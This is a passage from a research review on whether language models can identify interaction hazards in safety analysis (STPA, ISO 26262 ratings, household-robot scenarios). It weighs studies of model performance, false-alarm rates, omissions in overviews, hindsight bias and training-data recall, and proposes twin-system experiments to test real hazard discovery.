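Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, gave ChatGPT much less. They chose two systems for which human experts had already published an STPA. One brakes a car automatically before a collision, and the other adjusts electricity consumption to the available supply. They tried three ways of working:

- **One request:** they named the system and the method, and ChatGPT did the rest.
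- **Step by step:** they asked for each step of STPA in turn, without correcting the answers.
- **With experts:** safety experts revised each answer before asking the next question.

The published analysis listed four unsafe control actions for the command to apply the brakes. When given a single request, ChatGPT missed two of them: braking when there was no risk of a collision, and braking for too long or too short a time. The other two ways of working covered the experts' whole list and added to it. Qi and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT and experts together may outperform experts alone. This is plausible, but a list of four is easy to extend, and in the third way of working it is unclear how much the experts contributed to the result.

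They also tested control diagrams of different complexity and found no significant effect on the number or share of correct unsafe control actions. This seems to contradict Diemert and Weber, but the group with the simplest diagrams contained only five commands, so the test could easily have missed a decline. The wording of the request had a larger effect. A template that spelled out the parts of an unsafe control action raised the share of correct answers by about nine percentage points over a plain question, but it produced 1.5 fewer correct answers per command than a general instruction to act as a safety expert.

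In one answer about the electricity system, ChatGPT warned of conflicting commands, such as a local controller's command to increase consumption and the central controller's command to reduce it. This is an interaction hazard because each controller may be working as its designers intended. ChatGPT had received no document about either controller, so a model can evidently name an interaction hazard without combining documents. Finding such a hazard in a model's output therefore does not prove that the model combined documents.

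John Thomas, who wrote the *STPA Handbook* with Leveson, got a worse result. In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (2024), he describes giving ChatGPT the handbook and asking for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT listed component malfunctions, such as a fault in the temperature control, instead of states of the whole satellite, such as an unstable orbit. When Thomas asked it to treat the satellite as the system, it offered "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails", which is still a component failure.

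After two hours and 22 prompts, ChatGPT had produced two acceptable hazards. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA would need 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to carry it out. The comparison is informal, because Thomas helped to develop STPA, used only simple prompts and tried only one system. But listing malfunctions is a serious mistake for anyone looking for interaction hazards, because such a list leaves them out.

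These studies used models that are now two or more generations old, and a current model would probably avoid some of the mistakes. The studies' design would still have a weakness with a newer model, because none of the models received separate documents about the components.

### Risk factors for a household robot

Recent work comes closer to testing synthesis. In *ARGOS*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look for hazards that arise when a household robot carries out everyday instructions. Experts first wrote definitions, each describing one kind of person, environment or task. They defined a child, for example, as 80 to 120 centimetres tall and able to accelerate sideways at more than 2 m/s² within 0.3 seconds. A delivery requires the robot to reach the right place and let go at the moment the recipient takes hold.

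The program starts from a short scenario, such as a robot bringing hot soup while a child is playing. It finds the matching definitions and gives them to a language model along with the robot's specifications. The model must describe an accident caused by a combination of the factors. In this case, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child. The robot has not failed, and stopping would have been the right response if it had been carrying nothing.

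Each definition resembles a small component document, and none mentions the accident. The scenario adds the system-level fact that the child and the soup are in the same room. The model must then infer what follows, which is the second of the two steps in a synthesis.

Chen and colleagues compared ARGOS with a plain prompt and with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning about the physics. All three used the model DeepSeek-V3.2. Three people, who did not know which method had produced which scenario, rated a sample of 108 from 1 to 10, and so did another language model, Gemini 3 Pro:

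| Method | Realism, rated by people | Rare risks, rated by people | Rare risks, rated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.97 | 6.43 | 6.24 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 7.34 | 5.29 | 6.66 |
| ARGOS | 7.94 | 7.26 | 8.56 |

Step-by-step reasoning without the definitions made the scenarios more realistic but also more ordinary. In one case, the output described the risk of slipping six times in different words. The human reviewers marked this down, while the model acting as judge slightly preferred step-by-step reasoning to the plain prompt. Studies that rely only on a language model as judge may therefore reward repetition.

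The definitions seem to have helped by preserving details that a general label omits. In one scenario, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. With the plain prompt, the model treated the rose as an obstacle and limited the robot's speed, but a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. ARGOS looked up the thorns and limited the force instead. "Rose" is a fair one-word summary, but it omits the thorns, which are all that matters here, just as a one-line description of the alarm omits its exception.

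The test did not measure whether the model could find hazardous combinations, because the program chose which factors to combine and told the model that they caused an accident. A reader of manuals has to discover this. The model also could not reply that a combination was harmless, so the ratings don't measure false alarms. The prompt required an accident that would be impossible if either factor were missing, which is almost a definition of an interaction hazard. But the reviewers rated general qualities such as realism, and nobody scored whether a scenario met that requirement.

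### Rating a hazard that is already known

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built *SAFARI*, a much larger test, from the records of real car projects. Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers describe what a malfunction could lead to and then rate the danger. SAFARI contains 3,000 cases that certified engineers analysed this way in workshops. In all of them, the car produces drive force that nobody requested.

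The model receives the malfunction, the resulting hazard and nine details of the driving situation, such as the road, the weather and the speeds. It first describes the accident that could follow, then rates how often such a situation arises (exposure), how badly people could be hurt (severity) and how easily someone could avoid the accident (controllability). A fixed table converts the three ratings into a safety level. The lowest level is "QM", where ordinary quality management is enough, and the rest run from A to D, the strictest.

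The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, each with two kinds of prompt. They scored the safety levels by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all levels so that rare levels count as much as common ones. The best result was 0.261. A short set of hand-written rules scored 0.171, higher than five of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. On controllability alone, the rules scored higher than 13 of the 18.

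Asking the models to write out their reasoning made some errors much more common. The models rated 41.0 per cent of the cases that engineers had placed at levels A to C as needing no special measures, compared with 14.9 per cent when they did not write out their reasoning.

A language model scored each written description from 0 to 1 against the engineers' text. Its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180. The tested models were nearly perfect at identifying who was at risk, but the best score for the chain of events leading to the accident was only 0.200. Wu and colleagues attribute the low score mainly to the models leaving out context, such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility.

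The paper's own example suggests another cause. Engineers had described a car that accelerates on a downhill road and hits a vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model described a straight road and left out the distance, even though the distance was in the input. But the scenario as printed says only that the road is urban, so no reader could have known about the slope. If other cases are like this one, part of the low score reflects system-level facts that the engineers knew and the models did not.

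The controllability errors are harder to excuse. In one case, a car is already slowing down from 40 km/h when a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers thought a driver could usually avoid the accident and arrived at level B. The model gave the worst rating for controllability, which raised the level to D. Its rating apparently reflected how bad a collision would be and didn't account for the room to brake.

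SAFARI is good evidence that recent models judge risk poorly on realistic cases. It does not test whether they can discover interaction hazards, because every input already contains the hazard. A model never has to determine whether two programs that both work correctly could together produce the unwanted force. The results still matter for a synthesis, because its writer needs the same kind of judgement to decide which of many possible warnings deserve the reader's attention.

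### A tool that analyses its own design

Diemert and Weber asked every STPA question by hand. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates this. A language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure from a description of the system. Ordinary software then creates four empty slots for every command, one for each type of unsafe control action. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip a question by accident.

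Five models listed unsafe control actions for a car's emergency brake, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing system, with each model averaging between 45 and 183 per system. No safety engineer checked the lists, so these figures don't measure how many of the actions were correct.

In the main experiment, the tool analyzes its own design. Tetteh and colleagues had drawn up 21 principles for a good analysis and eight for running such a tool safely, such as keeping a record of every request to the model. They searched the tool's analysis for key phrases that matched these principles. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together covered 18 of the 21 analysis principles and all eight safety principles. Two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, covered 12 of the 21 and three of the eight.

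Tetteh and colleagues say that the stronger models derived the eight principles from the tool's design, but the models may have taken them from the prompt, which already contained all 29 principles. The prompt in their second test, on a program that reviews computer code, also contained all 29, so it may also be the source of the analysis's warnings about matters that the program's description never mentioned.

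Other results show that the models did more than copy. With the same principles in the prompt, the analyses of the three hardware systems matched none of the eight. When the prompt contained no principles, the weaker models still covered between four and five of the eight on average, more than they did with the full list. The models therefore fitted the concerns they raised to the type of system, such as an AI tool or a brake. This could be because they reasoned about the design or because they repeated what people usually say about AI tools.

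The content of the description also made a difference. Tetteh and colleagues rewrote the original 227-word description in a 66-word version and a 490-word version, both with the same components. The weaker models covered four of the eight principles with the short version, three with the original and all eight with the long one. Longer descriptions may lead to longer answers with more matching phrases. But the short version also left out the part of the tool that compares different models' answers, and the analysis did not mention it.

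One of the 21 principles given to the model is to look for interaction hazards, particularly where controllers share resources or exchange messages. The phrase search can show that the analysis discusses such hazards, but not whether any particular interaction is dangerous. The study includes no comparison with human experts.

### A comparison with experts

Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, compared its method with expert work. Its *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes the procedure. An engineer supplies a short account of the system, and the tool turns it into a list of what the system should do. The engineer corrects this list, and the model then proposes hazards, guided by categories from safety standards. Finally, the tool helps to rate the hazards the engineer has kept.

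The model also receives passages that a search program retrieved from a collection of safety knowledge. According to SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification*, the summary of a talk about the same work, the method listed better and more clearly structured hazards than an ordinary language model on one limited manufacturing case. It also took less of the experts' time than a traditional workshop, but its list was less complete than the one experts made on their own.

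The summary gives no figures and does not describe the hazards that the tool missed, so they may or may not have arisen from interactions. During the review, the engineer can also add system-level facts missing from the description, such as that a robot arm and a forklift use the same aisle, and the model then receives them. The result is therefore better evidence of what engineers and models can find together than of what a model could find alone.

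### Reasoning about the system or recalling typical hazards

A model that identifies a real hazard may have inferred it from the facts about this system or repeated a danger that people often associate with such systems. The two overlap, because reasoning about a house also uses general knowledge about heat and burglars, but only an inferred warning depends on the particular facts. A model that recalls "smart windows may open while nobody is home" would give the same warning even if the damp controller were in a cold bedroom.

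Recall of training material explains much of the early success. In Qi and colleagues' first arrangement, ChatGPT was given only the name of the system, so it had to rely on recall. Thomas noticed that some of ChatGPT's phrases seemed to come from published STPA examples, including outdated ones. Raeisdanaei and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a case from the *STPA Handbook*, which has been public since 2018. People supplied the losses, hazards and control diagram, and the model may have seen the published unsafe control actions during training.

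The water heater example is weak evidence of the same thing. In early trials, before Diemert and Weber told ChatGPT that there were no other dangerous events, it suggested that the water in the tank might freeze. In their published description, the surroundings are above 0 °C and the incoming water is at least 5 °C. If the early trials used the same description, ChatGPT named a typical danger of water tanks that could not occur in this one.

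There is also evidence of reasoning. The scenarios from ARGOS depended on the definitions the model received, and people rated them higher than scenarios that came from the model's general knowledge alone. In the apartment tests, Claude Sonnet 4 did better than chance on indirect conflicts from the rules alone, which also suggests reasoning. Current models probably both reason from the material they are given and draw on general knowledge, but the hazard-analysis studies cannot show in what proportion.

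A recalled warning can still be useful. Qi and colleagues hope that a model's broad knowledge will catch well-known risks that an analyst has overlooked. Recall is least helpful with unusual combinations. Many people have written about smart windows and burglars, but probably very few have written about an alarm that ignores windows opened by a humidity controller that misread heating as moisture.

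### Evidence that would separate them

The simplest check is to ask the model about hazards before it reads the documents. For example, a researcher could tell it only that a house has automatic heating, a damp controller and an alarm, and ask what might go wrong. If it already lists open windows, listing them again after reading the manuals is weak evidence that it combined information from them. Qi and colleagues' single-request experiment would make a good baseline, though they used it to test the model's abilities.

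Pairs of nearly identical systems, only one of which is hazardous, would give stronger evidence. For example, the familiar house could be paired with the same house whose damp controller opens the windows only above 26 °C, a temperature the heating never reaches. The model gets credit only if it warns about the heating in the first house and not in the second. A model that repeats typical hazards would treat the two houses alike, but it would score well on a test where every system was dangerous. The researcher can vary the other facts in the same way, such as by moving the controller to another room on the floor plan.

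Researchers can also withhold one document at a time, as *WildTrace* does with its pieces of evidence. Leaving out the floor plan, for example, would show whether a model's answer depended on it or on an assumption that the devices shared a room.

A model is less able to rely on recall when it is tested on unfamiliar systems. These could be unpublished designs, or invented devices with made-up names whose manuals state all the relevant physics. For example, a model cannot have read about a "brindle" that opens a valve when a "tarn" turns blue. But tests with invented devices also remove the general knowledge that helps a reader of real manuals. A model that fails them might still find hazards in an ordinary house, so these tests should supplement realistic ones.

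Finally, the model should state which facts led to each warning and where it found them. This helps a person check the warning, but the explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached it, because a model can recall a hazard first and find supporting passages afterwards. The evidence is stronger if the warning also disappears when someone changes a cited fact.

A full test would combine several of these checks with an open-ended request to say what could go wrong, and include some safe systems. The floor plan or wiring diagram would be just another document in the collection, and the researchers would count interaction hazards separately from failures. Human analysts should do the same task with the same documents and request. Their results are needed to judge whether a model that finds the open windows in half the houses has done badly or better than most people would.

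## What a warning or a clean overview is worth

A model could find the open windows in every house by warning about every group of three devices. These warnings wouldn't show that it had detected a hazard, because it would give the same list for a safe house.

### What counts as revealing a hazard

A synthesis reveals an interaction hazard if it contains a warning that meets these conditions:

- It singles out the dangerous combination from the many harmless ones.
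- It gives the causal path to the hazardous state, including any condition that nobody has confirmed.
- It cites the passages on which each step rests.

We can measure how well a reader singles out real hazards by dividing the share of them that the reader flags by the share of harmless combinations that the reader flags. A list of everything scores 1, so it carries no information. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well language models spot invented references in scientific papers. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91 per cent of them but also flagged 70 per cent of the genuine references, a ratio of 1.3. Claude Opus 4.7 caught the same share and flagged 15 per cent of the genuine ones, a ratio of about 6.

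The causal path matters because a warning can name the right devices but give the wrong reason. An owner who reads that the alarm may have a flat battery, for example, will replace the battery and do nothing about the windows.

Cited passages let the owner check the warning, and they seem to be safer than an explanation from a model. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI system had supposedly extracted from science articles. About 30 per cent of the answers were wrong. Each person had one kind of help:

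| Help | Average time per correct judgement | Judgements that were correct | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7 per cent | 71.5 per cent |
| Three relevant passages | 33.0 seconds | 83.1 per cent | 64.7 per cent |
| Explanation by a language model | 25.4 seconds | 80.8 per cent | 86.5 per cent |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but the groups made different mistakes. Judging from the averages, people given an explanation accepted about 60 per cent of the wrong answers, while those given the full article accepted 26 per cent and those given passages about 19 per cent. People given passages also rejected roughly one in six correct answers, so they might dismiss some real warnings.

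The comparison put explanations at a slight disadvantage. The researchers told participants that another AI would check each answer, but they had instructed that AI to justify the answer. A model that gave the case for and against a warning might mislead fewer people.

### Nine real warnings among 256

Suppose a system has 100 components and therefore 4,950 pairs, of which 10 are hazardous. A reader catches 90 per cent of the hazardous pairs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the harmless ones. This gives 0.9 × 10 = 9 real warnings and 0.05 × 4,940 = 247 false ones, so the precision is 9/256, or about 3.5 per cent.

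If *π* is the share of pairs that are hazardous, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless pairs that the reader flags, then:

precision = *πr* / (*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

Here *π* is only about 0.2 per cent, so most warnings are false alarms. Raising the recall to 100 per cent would lift the precision only to 3.9 per cent, while cutting *f* from 5 to 1 per cent would lift it to about 15 per cent. Kim and colleagues found the same problem in detecting invented references. If 2 per cent of references are invented, only about 16 per cent of those flagged by the most precise language model they tested would actually be invented. Wang and colleagues estimated a similar precision, 18.2 per cent, for SkillReact's matches.

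A precision of 3.5 per cent can still be useful. At ten minutes a pair, checking 256 warnings takes about 43 hours, while checking all 4,950 pairs takes 825. The engineers of a chemical plant should welcome such a list, but a family would probably ignore it.

Hospital prescribing software interrupts doctors with a warning when they order a drug that might interact with another the patient takes. According to *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, staff override up to 90 per cent of these alerts. Many of those overrides may be right. If alerts were correct 3.5 per cent of the time, a doctor ought to override nearly all of them. But *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that overriding becomes a habit and clinicians then overlook the alerts that could have prevented harm.

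### Ranking and a second check

An engineer with time to check only 20 of the 256 warnings, chosen at random, can expect to find 0.7 real hazards. A good ranking could put all nine real hazards among the first 20 without changing the precision of the full list. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, therefore scores systems that detect computer attacks by the share of attacks they find before false alarms exceed ten a day. A similar score would suit hazard warnings because it holds the reader's time fixed.

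A hazard can be overlooked if its warning is ranked too low. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital whose software sorted its alerts into three levels. Mandatory alerts stopped 96.9 per cent of the prescriptions concerned, warnings stopped 54.2 per cent, and reminders stopped 0.99 per cent. Mandatory alerts presumably left doctors less choice, so the difference isn't only due to how much attention doctors paid. Even so, a seriously dangerous prescription that the software had flagged with only a reminder would almost certainly have gone ahead. Language models may be bad at this sorting, given how poorly they rated risk in the SAFARI test.

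Another remedy is to check each warning again. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an example in which 5 per cent of suspected software flaws are real. A first check catches 90 per cent of the real flaws and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the false ones, so its precision is 14 per cent. A second check that confirms 85 per cent of the real flaws and 10 per cent of the false alarms raises the precision to 57 per cent. Applied to the 256 warnings, the same second check would leave about eight real ones and 25 false ones, a precision of about 24 per cent.

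A second check works only if it makes different mistakes from the first. A model that wrongly treats the heating and the damp controller as sharing a room will probably repeat the error when someone rewords the question. *Agentic Security* recommends using a model from another company, a different kind of evidence, or a rule-based check. For the house, the best second check is to look at which room each device is in.

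A second check can also remove real warnings. In Canale's simulation of a large computer network, a language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it reviewed, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. At those rates, only five or six of the nine real warnings would remain. Moving doubtful warnings to the end of the list is safer than deleting them, though few readers will reach them there.

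The way checks are combined can greatly affect how many false alarms they raise. Kim and colleagues used a rule-based program to settle the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combination caught 99 per cent of the invented references and wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of the genuine ones. When the model could instead call the same program at any point, it caught just as many but wrongly flagged 43 per cent, because it tended to treat a single failed search as proof that a reference was invented. Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test, so the rate of false alarms would probably be higher than 3.7 per cent elsewhere.

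### An overview without warnings

An overview may list no interaction hazards because the system has none, because the documents do not contain enough information to tell, or because whoever read them missed one. The wording can be identical in all three cases, but the overview's value is very different.

Of the 1,000 households that own the heating, the damp controller and the alarm, 300 have the first two devices in the same room and so have the hazard. If every household includes its floor plan, and a reader finds the hazard in 80 per cent of the homes that have it and raises no false alarms, the reader will warn 240 households and give the other 760 a clean overview. Sixty of those 760 have the hazard, so the chance that a household has it falls from 30 per cent to about 8 per cent after a clean overview.

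Without floor plans, a reader who warns only when certain gives all 1,000 households a clean overview. Each household's risk is still 30 per cent, the same as before the overview.

A list of warnings also gives no information about anything that isn't on it. If a system has ten hazards and a reader has an independent 90 per cent chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent.

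An overview that mentions no hazard is more informative if its writer records which combinations they considered and which facts were missing. "No hazard found between the heating and the damp controller, but their rooms are unknown" is much more useful than saying nothing. Models would need permission to say they cannot tell, and researchers would need to record how often they did. Without that record, a model could look accurate by answering only the easy questions.

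The value of an overview also depends on its purpose. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) discusses the 2006 crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in Afghanistan. The accident report concluded that those responsible for safety assurance had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than on looking for features that might be unsafe. If someone asks a model to summarise the evidence that a plant is safe, the absence of hazards in its answer is very little evidence that the plant has none.

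### How readers treat what is missing

People make too little allowance for omissions, even when they know the subject. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment with a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had six main causes and a seventh category, "all other problems". Students who saw it put 7.8 per cent of failures in the seventh category. Other students saw a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. They should have put 46.8 per cent under "other", but they put only twice as much there as the first group did.

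Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. In a further study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Leaving hazards out of an overview could therefore make a system look safer. The shortened diagrams already included a line for other problems, so a general note that "other hazards may exist" might not help much.

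Automated summaries contain many omissions that readers could miss. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a program that searches AI-written summaries of medical records for missing information. Two clinicians reviewed its findings for 25 hospital admissions, and the summaries averaged 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions that at least one clinician confirmed.

Readers may also be less inclined to look at the originals. *First Impressions* (2026) cites research in which people who saw an AI summary were less likely to click the links that followed. It also cites research in which AI summaries of polarised online discussions led readers to think opinion was balanced. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who received a model's explanation rated their trust in the AI behind the answers at 5.4 out of 7, against 4.1 with the full article and 4.3 with the passages.

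None of these experiments used hazard overviews, and an engineer who is legally responsible for a plant may read more carefully than a paid volunteer. But the mechanics' results are a reason not to count on expertise.

### Hazards that look obvious afterwards

After an accident, people overestimate how foreseeable it was. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a review that identified more than 800 articles about it. *Older and younger adults’ hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates it into misremembering one's earlier judgement, seeing the outcome as inevitable, and believing one could have predicted it. The third can distort any verdict on whether a set of documents revealed a hazard.

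In an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people judged the actual outcome to be 61 per cent likely under hindsight instructions and 50 per cent likely under foresight instructions. Those who began with hindsight lowered their estimates from 59 to 49 per cent when they switched to foresight. People can apparently correct a probability for what they have since learned, but it is harder to correct for the choice of what to read.

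Anyone who knows how Mars Polar Lander was lost will pick out the 1996 change summary, the software specification and the June 1997 leg test. The engineers had these among all the project's other papers, so giving someone only those three would not test whether the hazard was foreseeable.

In *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) gave groups of doctors the same clinical case with different endings, which were a suicide, a homicide or no incident. Researchers could likewise give two groups of engineers the same project documents, tell only one group about an accident, and compare how many in each call the hazard obvious.

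### Why famous accidents are poor tests

The accident report may be in a language model's training data. Accounts of the lander's loss have been public for more than 25 years, so a model's warning about a stored touchdown signal may simply be recalled from them.

Telling the model to ignore what it has learned does not solve this. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 forecasting questions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. Some of the events happened before the models' training data ended and others happened afterwards. The instruction removed only 48 per cent of the models' advantage on the earlier events.

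Question difficulty does not seem to explain the rest. DeepSeek-V3.2's training data covered the last quarter of 2024, but GPT-5.1's did not. On questions from that quarter, DeepSeek's average squared error was 0.136 and GPT-5.1's was 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose outcomes neither model could have known. Reading the models' reasoning would not have exposed the problem. About 99 per cent of the explanations from models trained to reason at length contained no sign of later knowledge, yet these models had the larger remaining advantage.

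Changing the names would do little to disguise a spacecraft with three legs, magnetic sensors and a premature engine shutdown. Researchers could pair the original design with the repaired one, in which the software resets the stored value, and check whether the model warns about both. But the repair is public, so the model may have memorized it too.

### A decisive experiment

*An STPA Primer* (2013) calls hazard analysis "investigating an accident before it happens". An experiment could take this literally:

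1. Researchers collect accidents and near misses that the model cannot know about, because they happened after its training or because the companies never published them.
2. They gather the project's documents as they stood the day before, including those that investigators later found irrelevant.
3. For each system they make a safe twin by changing one system-level fact, such as the room on a floor plan. Engineers confirm that the change removes the hazard.
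4. The model receives one set of documents at a time and an open request to say what could go wrong, with room for ten warnings.
5. Judges who know neither the author of a warning nor which twin had the accident decide whether it names the combination, the path and the passages.

A pair counts as a success only if the model warns about the dangerous twin but not the other. A model that can't tell the twins apart and warns about each with probability *p* succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25 per cent. Over 40 pairs, it would average at most ten successes, so 20 would be hard to explain by chance.

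A single total would depend on the mix of hazards, so the researchers should score the four cases separately, each with its own correct answer:

| What the reader needs | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| Documents alone | A definite warning |
| General knowledge | A warning that states the knowledge it adds |
| A missing system-level fact | A conditional warning that names the fact, then a definite answer once the researchers supply it |
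| A simulation | A request for a simulation, or the right result if the reader can run one |

When the decisive fact is missing, both twins have the same documents, so a reader should give the same conditional warning for both. A reader who declares the dangerous twin dangerous without conditions has made a lucky guess and should get no credit.

Human experts would receive the same documents and request as the model, and the researchers would randomly assign each expert to use STPA or their usual method. STPA analysts normally collect facts that the documents lack, so in a second round everyone, including the model, should be allowed to question someone who knows the system. Comparing the rounds would show how much each participant gains from asking questions.

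Analysts have been tested on hidden accidents before. Leveson and Thomas report that in some comparisons the analysts did not know about a past accident, and only those using STPA found its cause. The slides *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* list a blind study of this type, on a coolant injection system, for the US electricity research institute EPRI. Staff at the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, also used STPA to find real design flaws that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. These results are encouraging for STPA, but the blind comparisons were reported by the method's developers, and Leveson wrote in 2026 that scientific comparisons with traditional tools were only beginning. Nobody yet knows how many hidden hazards a good human analyst finds, so the experts' score would itself be a new finding.

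Counting false alarms would be the hardest part. A warning that matches no known accident may describe a danger that has not yet caused one, and marking it wrong would penalise the most perceptive reader. Engineers would have to check such warnings against the real system, which is slow and expensive. It would be cheapest to start with near misses from a single company's archive, because its engineers could still inspect the equipment.
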